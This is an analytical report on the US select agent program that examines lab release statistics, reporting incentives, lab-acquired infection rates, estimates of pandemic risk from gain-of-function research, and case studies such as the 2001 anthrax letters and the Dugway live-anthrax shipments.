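Releases in unregistered laboratories typically differ from those in registered ones. In a typical case, a hospital technician cultures blood from a feverish patient on an open bench, and days later a test identifies *Brucella*. Everyone who was near the bench may then need blood tests or antibiotics. The select agent rules require the hospital to report the release, but they do not require it to screen its staff, train them in high containment or admit inspectors. In 2015, 109 of the 111 qualifying releases in unregistered laboratories involved handling an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment.

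Registered laboratories had a wider mix of accidents. Of their 90 qualifying releases in 2015, 29 involved work outside a cabinet, 26 involved faulty or failed protective equipment, and 13 involved other equipment. Another 11 were needle sticks or cuts, seven were lapses in procedure, and four were animal bites or scratches.

Unregistered laboratories account for an even larger share of the people affected. In 2024, institutions gave health services, such as monitoring, blood tests or preventive drugs, to 945 people after a release. Of these, 876 worked in unregistered laboratories and 69 in registered ones. Unregistered laboratories averaged about 4.6 people per report, and registered laboratories averaged about 1.7 per report that involved an exposure. An open-bench accident can expose everyone in the room, and hospitals may also treat people who were nearby as a precaution. CDC noted that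 some of the people counted in its 2015 figures may never have been exposed to a live agent.

The program and the reporting laboratories agreed that 42 of the 273 releases had posed minimal or no risk of exposure. All 42 appear to have come from registered laboratories, because the program attributes the exposures to 41 registered and 190 unregistered entities, which together account for the other 231 releases. About half of the registered laboratories' reports therefore concerned events that probably exposed nobody.

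Registered laboratories filed 83 release reports in 2024, or roughly one for every three of the 230 registered entities. Of the 8,902 people with approved access, 69 received health services, or about 8 per 1,000.

Like other rates based on the number of approved people, this one doesn't account for how much work each person does. Its numerator is also imprecise because it includes people who received care as a precaution and could count the same person twice.

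The Army's infectious disease institute has published the number of times people entered its laboratories, which is a better denominator than the number of approved people. In 2010, according to CIDRAP, staff entered its BSL-3 laboratories 40,631 times and had 34 safety incidents, 15 of which were possible exposures, or about one for every 2,700 entries. If the national rate in 2024 was the same and each exposure involved one person, 69 people would correspond to about 187,000 entries, or 21 a year for each approved person. A scientist who entered 200 times a year would then have about a 7 percent chance of a possible exposure each year, more than nine times the national average. The exact figures mean little because they extrapolate from one institute in one year, but they show how far an average over all approved people can understate the risk to those who do most of the laboratory work.

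The program could collect this denominator with little extra work, because registered entities must already log every entry to areas that hold select agents. Each entity could add up its log once a year and report the total.

The release rate for unregistered laboratories needs a different denominator, such as the number of samples found to contain a select agent. In 2024 laboratories notified CDC of 817 human specimens that contained one. The 190 releases in unregistered laboratories equal nearly one for every four of these specimens. The comparison is imperfect because some releases involved animal samples, and because a registered reference laboratory often identifies the agent after a hospital has already handled the specimen. Even so, it suggests that a hospital receiving such a sample has a substantial chance of exposing its staff.

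### More accidents or better reporting

Henkel and colleagues attributed the increase up to 2010 to better reporting. CDC had been teaching laboratories about the requirement and issued guidance in early 2008. The researchers were CDC officials and so had an interest in that explanation, but other evidence supports it.

Reports to CDC rose 17-fold from 2004 to 2010. The number of registered BSL-3 laboratories roughly tripled between 2004 and 2008, while the number of people with CDC approval grew by only a quarter. Even if the amount of work tripled, that leaves a fivefold increase, which must come from more accidents per hour of work or from laboratories reporting a larger share of accidents. If accidents had become five times as frequent, infections should have risen too, but the government confirmed only one or two a year among laboratory workers from 2007 to 2010. These numbers are too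 small to rule out some increase in accidents, but a fivefold one seems unlikely. Hospitals must also have been receiving infected samples in 2004, when very few laboratories of any kind reported an exposure, which suggests that some exposures went unreported.

A reporting rule can greatly change an incident rate. Between 2010 and 2011, the rate in the Army institute's BSL-4 laboratories rose almost fivefold, from 0.054 to 0.261 percent of entries. The institute had begun recording small pinholes and tears in the outer layer of gloves to find out which gloves performed badly. Over the same period, possible exposures in those laboratories fell from three to one.

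The evidence since 2009 does not show clearly whether laboratory accidents became less frequent. Registered laboratories reported between 83 and 122 releases in each year in the table, with no upward trend. The 2015 figure is 122 if it includes 32 spills that stayed inside containment and did not legally count as releases, and 90 if it does not. That is between 0.31 and 0.42 releases per registered entity in 2015, compared with 0.36 in 2024. The accident rate may have stayed the same, or accidents may have fallen while reporting became more complete.

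All of the growth in reported releases between 2015 and 2024 came from unregistered laboratories, whose reports rose from 111 to 190. These laboratories may have come across select agents more often. CDC's estimate from around 2021 was 917 identifications a year, and it received reports of 1,391 in 2024. About a quarter of the 2024 identifications were of genetic material from a single virus, mostly in animals and mosquitoes, and these are unlikely to have exposed many people. The remaining increase is too small to explain much of the rise in releases, so better awareness in hospitals probably contributed.

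The figures for 2025 will probably fall for a reason unrelated to safety. When CDC proposed removing three species of *Brucella* from the list, one commenter called *Brucella* the top laboratory-acquired infection that clinical laboratories report and warned that hospitals would stop reporting exposures. CDC agreed that a small dose can infect people but stressed that the disease is treatable, rarely fatal and seldom passed between people. The removal took effect in January 2025. The three species accounted for 229 of the 817 human specimens in 2024, or 28 percent, so a large share of hospital exposures may now go uncounted while the danger to technicians stays the same.

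### The institutions that report nothing

From 2013 to 2015, 201 of 275 registered entities reported no theft, loss or release, according to the inspector general. CDC worried that entities with no reports might be hiding or missing accidents, and might be riskier than those that reported regularly. It asked the inspector general to find out more.

The roughly 315 registered entities filed about 360 reports in total over those three years. If accidents had occurred at random across entities and every one had been reported, about 30 percent of entities would have reported nothing. The actual share was 73 percent, so some entities either have far more accidents than others or report a far larger share of them.

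Size explains part of the gap in incident reporting. HHS OIG surveyed 21 entities in 2017, of which 14 had reported at least one incident since registering and seven had reported none. The 14 averaged nine laboratories and four lead scientists, compared with three laboratories and two lead scientists for the seven. Both groups had been registered for an average of 12 years. Only one of the seven used its registered space purely for storage, so the other six had some opportunity for accidents.

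The inspector general found no evidence that any of the 21 were underreporting. The seven said they had never had a reportable incident, and CDC's inspectors had not cited any of them for failing to report between 2013 and 2015. These findings are weak evidence of full reporting. Inspectors can cite an institution only for an incident that left some trace, and the inspector general's staff did not check the answers. The office that asked the questions can also fine institutions that break the rules, so respondents had good reason not to admit an unreported accident. The sample was deliberately varied and too small to represent all registered entities. Some institutions do conceal incidents, and Texas A&M University failed to report a worker's infection in 2006.

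Ten of the 21 named something that did or could discourage reporting, and eight of those mentioned fear of the consequences. Five feared punishment and four feared damage to their reputation. Three called the process burdensome or restrictive. When asked what would help, 11 wanted a process that did not punish people for reporting, and wanted staff to know they would not be punished. One described the prevailing attitude as "guilty first". Another suggested a separate form for releases, because the existing form covers both torn gloves and theft and so implies a crime. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety specialist at the University of Chicago, made a similar argument to CIDRAP in 2013, saying that treating laboratory exposures as an occupational health matter would encourage people to report them.

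The fear that reporting an incident would lead to punishment had some basis in the early years. CDC's reports to Congress show that officials referred the institution for investigation after nine of the 83 incident reports made before 2007, 13 of the 71 made in 2007 (six of which concerned one institution), and four of the 116 made in 2008. In 2024 the program received 282 reports and made only one referral of any kind, over inventory and records. The chance that a report will lead to a referral has fallen from nearly one in five in 2007 to well under one in 100. Reporting grew as this risk fell, which fits the idea that punishment deters reporting, but CDC was also publicizing the reporting requirement at the time.

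Staff who don't trust their own institution can report concerns confidentially through hotlines run by the inspectors general of HHS and the Department of Agriculture. The two offices have received no more than five such reports in any year since 2015. That could mean that little goes unreported, or that few people know about or trust the hotlines.

### Agents that nobody knew were there

Registered institutions can at least check their freezers against an inventory, but since 2003 laboratories have also been finding select agents that they were not registered to hold. CDC's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register reported "at least 100 instances", and later accounts repeat its figure. The total seems to include both unregistered institutions and registered ones that found an agent not listed on their certificates, but CDC did not give separate counts.

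Many of the samples discovered had belonged to scientists who left without handing them to anyone. Some were labeled with obsolete names, so a reader might not have recognized a listed pathogen. Others were in laboratories that had stopped using them, in some cases decades before the rules existed.

The hundred cases over 21 years, about five a year, are only those that people happened to find and chose to report. An institution that does not believe it has select agents has no Responsible Official, no inspections by the program and no legal reason to search its freezers. Even registered institutions, which must inspect themselves every year, find forgotten samples. In 2024 the program told the FBI about two cases of select agents outside registered space or missing from an inventory. The number of forgotten samples in the country's universities, hospitals and companies is unknown and could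 be much larger than 100.

Unlisted samples weaken the evidence on theft and loss, because a laboratory can't report a missing vial it didn't know it had. The absence of reported thefts is therefore evidence only about the material that institutions have listed.

The law that gave curators a reason to destroy their collections also discourages people from reporting forgotten samples. Someone who finds an old vial can report it and risk a penalty, or quietly destroy it. Destroying it removes the hazard but leaves no record, so no one can learn how often such vials are found. The count would be more reliable if institutions were guaranteed not to be punished for promptly reporting old samples. The program has generally been lenient, but a written rule would be more reassuring.

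CDC's 2024 proposal would make clear that anyone who finds an unregistered select agent must report it immediately, on a new form designed for discoveries. Laboratories had been reporting such finds on the form for thefts, losses and releases, which was not designed to record how a forgotten sample came to be there. According to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a training company, CDC took public comments on the new form from September 8 to November 9, 2026.

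## Infections, deaths and estimated accident rates

From 2004 to 2010, laboratories reported to CDC that 11 people had caught a select agent at work. None died or infected anyone else. The program also says that nobody has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. These numbers are too small to show whether the rules improved safety, and they are a poor guide to the chance of a rare and disastrous escape. Scientists' estimates of that chance, starting from the same 11 infections, differ by a factor of more than a million.

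### Eleven infections in seven years

Of the 11 people infected, six caught *Brucella*, four caught tularemia and one caught the valley fever fungus, according to CIDRAP's account of the study by Henkel and colleagues. About 10,000 people a year had approved access, so the CDC officials put the rate at 1.6 infections per 10,000 workers a year. They considered this low compared with the rate of work-related illness across scientific research and development, which was 22.3 per 10,000 workers in 2006 and 15.9 in 2009. But that broader rate covers all work-related illnesses, including rashes and hearing loss, while the laboratory rate covers only infections with listed agents.

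Counting by hours worked gives a much higher infection rate. NIAID recorded three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work in its own BSL-3 laboratories from 1982 to 2003. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, convert this to about one infection per 100 years of full-time work, roughly 60 times the CDC rate. At the NIAID rate, a person working full time in such a laboratory for 30 years would have about a one in four chance of infection. The gap exists partly because many people with approval rarely enter a laboratory. NIAID may also have counted infections with pathogens that are not on the list.

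Both counts miss infections that nobody noticed. *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a select agent, causes melioidosis, which can be fatal. In 2008–2014, samples at 81 US laboratories turned out to contain the bacterium, and 48 of these led to an accidental exposure, according to *Occupational Laboratory Exposures to Burkholderia pseudomallei in the United States*. The review *Biosafety and biosecurity for Burkholderia pseudomallei and Burkholderia mallei* lists 160 incidents up to 2024, in which 855 people were exposed and none became ill. But 12 percent of those people had antibodies to the bacterium, and in five the level rose fourfold, which usually indicates a recent infection. The others may have acquired their antibodies earlier. There were therefore probably at least five infections, which a count of illnesses would miss.

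### What published cases leave out

Researchers get a longer and wider view by collecting cases from journals, databases and news reports. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found 309 infected people in 94 reports. Eight of them died: three from meningococcal infection, two from plague, and one each from *Salmonella*, Ebola and the prion that causes mad cow disease. Some of the same researchers extended the period to 2024 in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counting 712 infections in 250 reports. Research laboratories accounted for 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories for 227 infections and five deaths.

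The second search covered about three more years than the first and found more than twice as many infections. If both searches had been equally thorough, laboratories would have had about 400 infections in those three years, roughly nine times as many per year as before. It is far more likely that the second search was wider or accepted more kinds of reports.

An infection enters a review like these only if a doctor recognizes it, someone traces it to the laboratory, and someone publishes an account. Most journals have little interest in mild illnesses, so a few large investigations can dominate the totals. In Blacksell and colleagues' review, one *Salmonella* outbreak among students and staff of microbiology laboratories in 38 US states accounts for 109 of the 309 infections, and some of those infected were probably children who lived with a student or worker. The United States has 77 percent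 of the cases, probably more because of its public health investigators and English-language journals than because its laboratories are more dangerous.

Two comparisons suggest that the published record misses many laboratory infections. A survey in Belgium found 94 between 2007 and 2012, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, while Blacksell and colleagues found 28 for the whole of Europe in almost 22 years. Of the 11 select agent infections in the CDC reports for 2004–2010, 10 involved tularemia or two species of *Brucella*. Blacksell and colleagues found 11 US infections with the same three bacteria over their entire period. At the rate CDC recorded, there would have been about 31, so they probably found only about a third.

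Publication bias also raises the reported share of infections that are fatal, because a death is more likely to be written up than a mild illness. In Blacksell and colleagues' review, 2.6 percent of the people died. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, or 2.9 percent. Antibiotics should have greatly lowered that share since 1951, which suggests that many mild infections are now missing from the record.

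*Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,126 incidents, of which 81 were fatal and 148 led to outbreaks of at least five cases. That is about one outbreak for every eight incidents, which is far too high to be a true rate. None of the 639 releases reported to CDC from 2004 to 2010 led to an infection spreading from a worker to anyone else. Comparisons among the incidents are more useful. Deaths depended mainly on how dangerous the pathogen was, while outbreaks depended more on the kind of work and the people doing it. Incidents in higher-containment facilities were less likely to have serious consequences.

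The largest laboratory outbreak in these reviews was of brucellosis, a treatable disease that rarely spreads between people. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* escaped and infected 10,528 people. This matters for the design of the select agent list, which ranks pathogens largely by the harm they could do.

### No trend before and after the rules

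Researchers had recorded nearly 4,000 laboratory infections worldwide by 1976, compared with 309 in the 2023 review. Ross and Harper (2023) conclude in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, a Chatham House paper on the same research, that these figures cannot show a trend because the older studies also surveyed laboratory staff directly and so picked up unpublished cases.

Infection rates are also hard to compare. ISID's *Laboratory Areas*, a guide from an infectious disease society, cites American surveys from 1978 to 1986 that found 3 to 3.5 infections per 1,000 laboratory employees a year. The select agent rate of 1.6 per 10,000 is about a twentieth of that, but the surveys covered infections of all kinds, while CDC counted only those from listed agents. The same guide cites an estimate of 1 to 5 per 1,000 for more recent years, which would mean no clear change from the earlier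 surveys.

*Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025) reports in its summary that incidents declined as international biosafety regulations came in. In their discussion, though, the researchers date the decline from 2021 and call it inconclusive because of gaps in reporting. A decline that began in 2021 is much too late to be an effect of rules from 2003. It may reflect a publishing delay, since accounts of recent infections take years to appear. The researchers also cite the Select Agent Program as proof that strict regulation reduces incidents, but they have no denominator for calculating an incident rate in American laboratories, and the Lanzhou leak accounts for 88 percent of the infections they counted.

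NIAID's record for 1982–2003 is the closest thing to a baseline because it ends as the rules begin and measures infections against hours worked. It shows three infections in 634,500 hours. A matching count for later years would allow the best available before-and-after test, but still a weak one. If the rules had halved the infection rate, one or two infections would be expected in the next 634,500 hours instead of three, and chance alone could easily cause that difference.

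### Zero deaths since 2003

The program's best-known safety statistic, that no worker has died since 2003, covers only deaths "due to work with these agents in regulated labs" (CDC, 2020, *Select Agents and Toxins: Keeping Lifesaving Research Safe and Secure*). Program officials make a similar statement each year. In 2021, for example, they said that none of 177 reported releases had killed a worker or spread to another person.

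The statement appears to be true as worded, but it leaves out unlisted pathogens, exempted strains and unregistered laboratories. The review of Asia-Pacific infections cites a count of 34 published laboratory infections in the United States from 2000 to 2009, four of them fatal. Any of those deaths after 2003 must have fallen outside the program's definition.

A simple calculation shows how much safety the zero can prove. Suppose each worker has the same small chance *p* of dying from the work in any year. The chance that nobody dies in *n* person-years is then about e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* person-years without a death, one can be 95 percent confident that

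*p* < 3 ÷ *n*

Between about 8,400 and 10,400 people have had approved access to dangerous pathogens in most years since 2003, or roughly 200,000 person-years in total. When an event has not been observed, the rule of three sets the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate at about 3 divided by the exposure. The upper limit on the death rate is then 3 ÷ 200,000, or 1.5 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If people with approval work in the laboratory for only a tenth of full-time hours on average, the limit is 15 per 100,000 full-time years.

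Zero deaths is also close to the number expected from the infection rate. At 1.6 infections per 10,000 people a year, 200,000 person-years would produce about 31 infections. If 2.6 percent were fatal, as in the published cases, there would be 0.8 deaths on average and a 44 percent chance of none. That fatality rate is probably too high, so the true chance of no deaths is probably higher. A record without deaths would therefore be unsurprising even if the rules had not made the work safer.

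The record is even weaker evidence about escapes. If each of today's 230 registered institutions had a one in 10,000 chance every year of starting an outbreak outside its walls, there would be one outbreak every 43 years on average, and a better than even chance of seeing none since 2003. To rule out such a risk with 95 percent confidence, regulators would need 30,000 institution-years without an outbreak, which would take 130 years. Worker deaths don't measure this risk either, because an infection mild enough for someone to keep going to work and to the shops may be the one that spreads.

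### The Chicago plague death

On September 13, 2009, a 60-year-old University of Chicago researcher died of plague about 13 hours after he reached a Chicago hospital. He had studied a weakened strain of the plague bacterium. Some countries had used the strain as a live vaccine, and it was not known to make healthy adults ill, according to the University of Chicago's *Rare infection may have caused death of Chicago scientist*.

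CDC's *Fatal Laboratory-Acquired Infection with an Attenuated Yersinia pestis Strain*, the official report, confirms that regulators had excluded the strain from the select agent list, so the rules did not cover it. A laboratory on another floor of the building worked with a virulent plague strain that was on the list, but tests showed that the man had caught the weakened one. The program can therefore say that no worker has died from regulated work.

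Regulators had good reason to exclude the strain. It is weak because it cannot easily acquire iron, and in CDC's tests it killed fewer than 3 percent of mice even at the highest dose. But the researcher had hemochromatosis, an inherited disorder that causes iron to build up in the body, and nobody seems to have known this until the autopsy. CDC suggested that the extra iron may have made up for the strain's defect. He also had diabetes, which can make bacterial infections worse. A risk assessment based on the typical worker will miss a danger like this.

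The investigators found that the man had skipped required safety courses and did not always wear gloves, but they found no major fault in the laboratory's equipment. Nobody could identify when he was infected. He told his supervisor on September 10 that he was ill. Laboratory policy called for anyone with symptoms consistent with plague to go to the university's occupational health clinic, but he had gone to an ordinary outpatient clinic, which referred him to an emergency department for suspected flu. Neither that clinic nor the hospital recorded his occupation. A hospital doctor learned of it only on September 16, and the hospital alerted the city's health department two days later. Health officials then offered antibiotics to his 30 coworkers and 65 other close contacts, and found no further infections.

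Select agent registration would have brought annual checks of training records, which might have caught the missed courses. It is less clear that registration would have got him to the right doctor, since the laboratory already had a policy for that. Eight days passed between his first clinic visit and the alert, so a contagious virus would have had at least that long to spread. The models that estimate the chance of a pandemic depend heavily on such delays.

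The case also shows how unreliable small counts can be. Blacksell and colleagues list two fatal plague infections in American laboratories since 2000. CDC described the Chicago case as the country's first known laboratory plague infection since 1959, so the second death either happened later or is probably the same death counted twice.

### From infections to the chance of a pandemic

Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Inglesby, who worked at a biosecurity center, published their estimate two months after the 2014 funding pause began. They supported the pause and wanted an impartial body to calculate the risks before the pause was lifted. As an illustration, they calculated the risk of work with a newly made, transmissible form of bird flu.

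They divided the four of CDC's 11 infections that happened in BSL-3 laboratories by 2,044 laboratory-years (292 laboratories over seven years). They then multiplied the result by the chance that one infected worker would start a worldwide epidemic, which was 10 to 20 percent in one simulation and 5 to 60 percent in simpler models. The table repeats their calculation.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
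| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year** | **0.01%** | **0.1%** |
| Share of the world's 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in such a pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.6 million |

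Lipsitch and Inglesby put expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million. This is an average over many hypothetical years, nearly all of which would have no deaths. They printed their low estimate of deaths in a pandemic as 2 million, but their inputs multiply to about 17 million, which also fits their final result. Using NIAID's infection rate instead of CDC's, they estimated a 0.05 to 0.6 percent chance of a pandemic per full-time worker per year.

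They said the figures might be too high because most of this work takes place in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories, whose staff may have vaccines and antiviral drugs, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. They also said the figures might be too low because they had counted infections only at BSL-3 but divided by laboratories at all levels, and because other countries doing such work may have weaker standards.

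The denominator is also a problem, because the 292 "laboratories" were almost certainly registered institutions, many of which have several laboratories. GAO's counts of registered BSL-3 laboratories imply roughly 7,000 laboratory-years over the period. The infection rate would then be about 0.06 percent per laboratory-year, and the chance of a pandemic 0.003 to 0.03 percent. Unreported infections would raise the estimate.

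Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, drew on the same CDC counts. They were responding to 22 virologists who had announced their interest in making H7N9 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. Such calculations matter because small yearly risks add up. If *N* laboratories work for *T* years, each with a yearly risk *p*, the chance of at least one pandemic is

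1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *T*)

Officials had identified 18 NIH projects that might fall under the funding pause. If 18 laboratories did such work for ten years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would give a 2 to 16 percent chance of causing a pandemic. With the corrected denominator, the chance would be 0.5 to 5 percent.

### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier answered them in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He is a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam who led some of the disputed experiments. He argued that historical averages were the wrong starting point for a specially built laboratory whose staff use sealed cabinets, work in pairs when handling animals, and are vaccinated against the virus they study. None of CDC's 11 infections involved a virus, so he took the risk to be less than one infection in 70,000 person-years and then lowered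 that estimate step by step. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed every step in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

| Fouchier's step | His factor | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | Below 1 in 70,000 | Zero cases allow up to three; many approved people are rarely in the laboratory |
| Better facility and training | 10 times safer | The number is arbitrary, and people still make mistakes |
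| Vaccine and antiviral drug prevent infection | 14 times safer | Existing infection rates already include such protection; neither may work on a new strain |
| Vaccine and drug make an infected worker less contagious | 100 times safer | Nearer 5 to 8 times, and only if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine after exposure | 100 times safer | Also arbitrary, and also depends on noticing |
| Virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times safer | Contradicts the reason for doing the experiments |

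Fouchier multiplied these together for the ten people with access to his laboratory and concluded that the laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once every 33 billion years. He compared this with natural influenza pandemics, which occur about every 30 years. He also thought the death rates in the other calculation were unrealistic because mild cases of H5N1 go uncounted. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence that large numbers of mild cases had been missed.

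Their objection to his starting point is correct. The rule of three applied to no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years gives an upper limit of 0.15 percent a year, hardly different from the 0.2 percent they had used. His later steps matter even more, because three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, raise his estimate from 330,000 years to 33 billion. Without these numbers and with NIAID's infection rate, the estimate falls to less than 500 years. That figure is too pessimistic, since sealed cabinets and vaccination must provide some protection, but no one had measured how much.

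Several of Fouchier's safeguards also protect only against accidents inside his own laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that in three accidents at CDC in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of high containment believing it was harmless or less dangerous than it was, so the recipients had no reason to take precautions.

The argument about ferrets affects the benefits as well as the risks. Fouchier had described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and scientists had justified the experiments as a way to learn which natural strains might threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of the strains adapted to ferrets were dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high, but health officials who used the results to identify threatening strains would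 be wrong three times out of four.

Fouchier has a stronger case that the rate should reflect the kind of pathogen and laboratory. Ten of CDC's 11 infections were bacterial, and the other was fungal. The best evidence on respiratory viruses comes from the SARS virus, which escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Only one person fell ill in each of the Singapore and Taiwan escapes. In Beijing, two people caught the virus in the laboratory, and nine others caught it before health officials stopped the outbreak. Three escapes without a pandemic are compatible with almost any figure in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of 5 to 60 percent, and SARS generally spreads less easily than influenza.

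Fouchier suggested that the select agent program had probably helped make recent infection records better than older ones. Lipsitch and Inglesby said the claim that the program necessarily strengthens biosafety was unsupported. Neither side had infection rates from the same laboratories before and after 2003, which would be needed to settle the question.

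## What investigations of major failures found

Counts of infections and releases reveal little about why containment fails. Investigators have examined a handful of failures at American laboratories since 2001 in much more depth. Most involved staff who thought a live pathogen was dead, did not know a pathogen was in the building, or kept quiet about an infection, rather than a break-in or a failed wall or filter. Federal inspectors discovered only one of the seven failures described here.

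### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and to news organizations in New York and Florida. Twenty-two people fell ill, about 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail center stayed closed for more than three years. The federal rule then in force covered only shipments, so it did not require a laboratory to vet its scientists or track who used its own cultures.

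The FBI concluded that an insider had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case against Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. By 2007, genetic tests had linked the spores in the letters to a single flask of spores that Ivins had created and kept there. Investigators ruled out everyone else who had access to the flask or to the samples Ivins had sent to two other laboratories. Just before each mailing, Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night, a habit he did not have before or afterward, and he could not explain why. He had also feared that the government would end his vaccine program, which revived after the attacks. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors had sought an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

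The scientific evidence in the case is weaker than the FBI first suggested. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) agreed that the mailed spores resembled those in the flask, but found that the data did not rule out other sources. The FBI had not fully explored whether the same mutations could have arisen independently. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) added that one of the FBI's four contractors had skipped a step in checking its genetic test, and that none had calculated the level of confidence in its results. GAO took no position on who was guilty.

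The FBI replied that science was never its only basis for naming Ivins, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*. That is true, but the other evidence partly depends on the science. Investigators could eliminate every other suspect only because tracing the spores to the flask had shortened their list. If the spores came from somewhere else, the list was too short. The FBI had already spent years investigating another former institute scientist, Steven Hatfill, before clearing him through the genetic work.

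A panel of psychiatrists reviewed Ivins's records at a federal judge's request. It concluded that his decades of mental health problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens, according to *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011). Good Morning America reported that the information was in his medical record and available to anyone who had pursued it. The panel's conclusion holds whether or not he mailed the letters, so his clearance matters more than his guilt for anyone designing rules.

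The FBI check that began in 2003 would probably not have stopped him either. It screens for people a court has committed to a mental institution, and Ivins was involuntarily committed only weeks before his death. He kept his job for years after the check began. The suitability reviews that Tier 1 laboratories have had to run since 2012 fit this case better because they continue for as long as someone has access.

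### The infection that Texas A&M did not report

In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used in experiments with *Brucella*. The university learned the diagnosis that April but did not tell CDC immediately, although the rules required it to. It also failed to report that three other workers had antibodies suggesting exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

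CDC found out a year later, after the Sunshine Project, a small Austin group that campaigned against biological weapons, obtained the university's records under the state's public records law. Its investigators then found more violations, including experiments the program had not approved, people working without clearance and missing vials. CDC halted all the university's select agent work in mid-2007. In 2008 the university paid $1 million, about half of everything HHS had collected in select agent fines by September 2009.

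The failure was partly due to confusion. In *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, testimony to Congress, GAO's chief technologist Rhodes (2007) concluded from the case that laboratories needed a clearer definition of an exposure, training in the particular agent their staff handled, and a way to tell doctors what their patients worked with. Two years later, the doctors who treated the Chicago plague victim did not know his occupation.

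This university was fined for hiding an infection, which may have helped by giving other institutions a reason to report theirs. Reports rose over the next two years, but nobody can say how much the case contributed.

### Three failures in 2014

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria to kill them, found no growth when it tested them, and sent the samples to other laboratories on the campus that had less protection. About a week later a worker noticed bacteria growing on plates left over from the test. The incident may have exposed more than 80 employees, according to *Concerns Over Federal Select Agent Program Oversight of Dangerous Pathogens* (2018), the record of a November 2017 hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. None of them became ill. CDC's inquiry found that the staff had used a procedure nobody had shown to work on anthrax spores, and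 that a harmless strain would have served their purpose.

Earlier that year, staff at a CDC influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory. The poultry researchers alerted the influenza laboratory in May, after their chickens died, but CDC's leaders did not hear about it until July. The six-week delay in reporting the contamination within CDC was a management failure, separate from the original laboratory error.

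On July 1, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employee clearing a storage room on the NIH campus near Washington found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. Under an international agreement, only two laboratories, one at CDC and one in Russia, may keep smallpox. The FDA had been renting the room from NIH, whose annual safety inspections had missed the vials. Registering the virus would have required the FDA to keep an inventory, but the FDA did not know it had the virus.

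CDC closed the two laboratories responsible for the anthrax and influenza incidents. On July 11 it stopped shipments of its most hazardous biological materials, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. The White House asked federal agencies to search their freezers, and that October it announced the funding pause on gain-of-function research. Even so, in December CDC staff mistakenly sent on a sample that may have contained live Ebola virus, possibly exposing a technician.

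### Live anthrax from Dugway

The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah supplied laboratories with killed anthrax bacteria for developing and testing detection equipment. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found that its supposedly dead sample contained live bacteria. The Defense Department then discovered, as GAO reported in 2017, that Dugway had shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories worldwide over 12 years, though nobody fell ill.

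The select agent rules do not apply to dead bacteria, so they stopped covering a sample as soon as Dugway declared it dead. The program did not approve the shipment, and the recipients did not need registration, cleared staff or high containment. These packages are therefore missing from the reassuring shipping record that Shelby and colleagues compiled.

Dugway tested a small part of each batch for surviving spores. If a batch contains 10 live spores and the laboratory tests one-twentieth of it, the chance that all 10 are in the untested part is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A laboratory could therefore follow this procedure perfectly and still pass most such batches. When the Defense Department retested the batches Dugway had kept, about half contained live bacteria.

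Other laboratories made the same mistake as Dugway. In a 2016 review, GAO identified 21 incidents of incomplete killing between 2003 and 2015, but said the true total was unknown. The program knew of only 10 of them, partly because its reporting form had no question about such failures. The same problem can occur with toxins. In November 2016 the Department of Homeland Security found that, several times since 2011, a private laboratory had mistakenly sent one of the department's training centers ricin that could still poison people.

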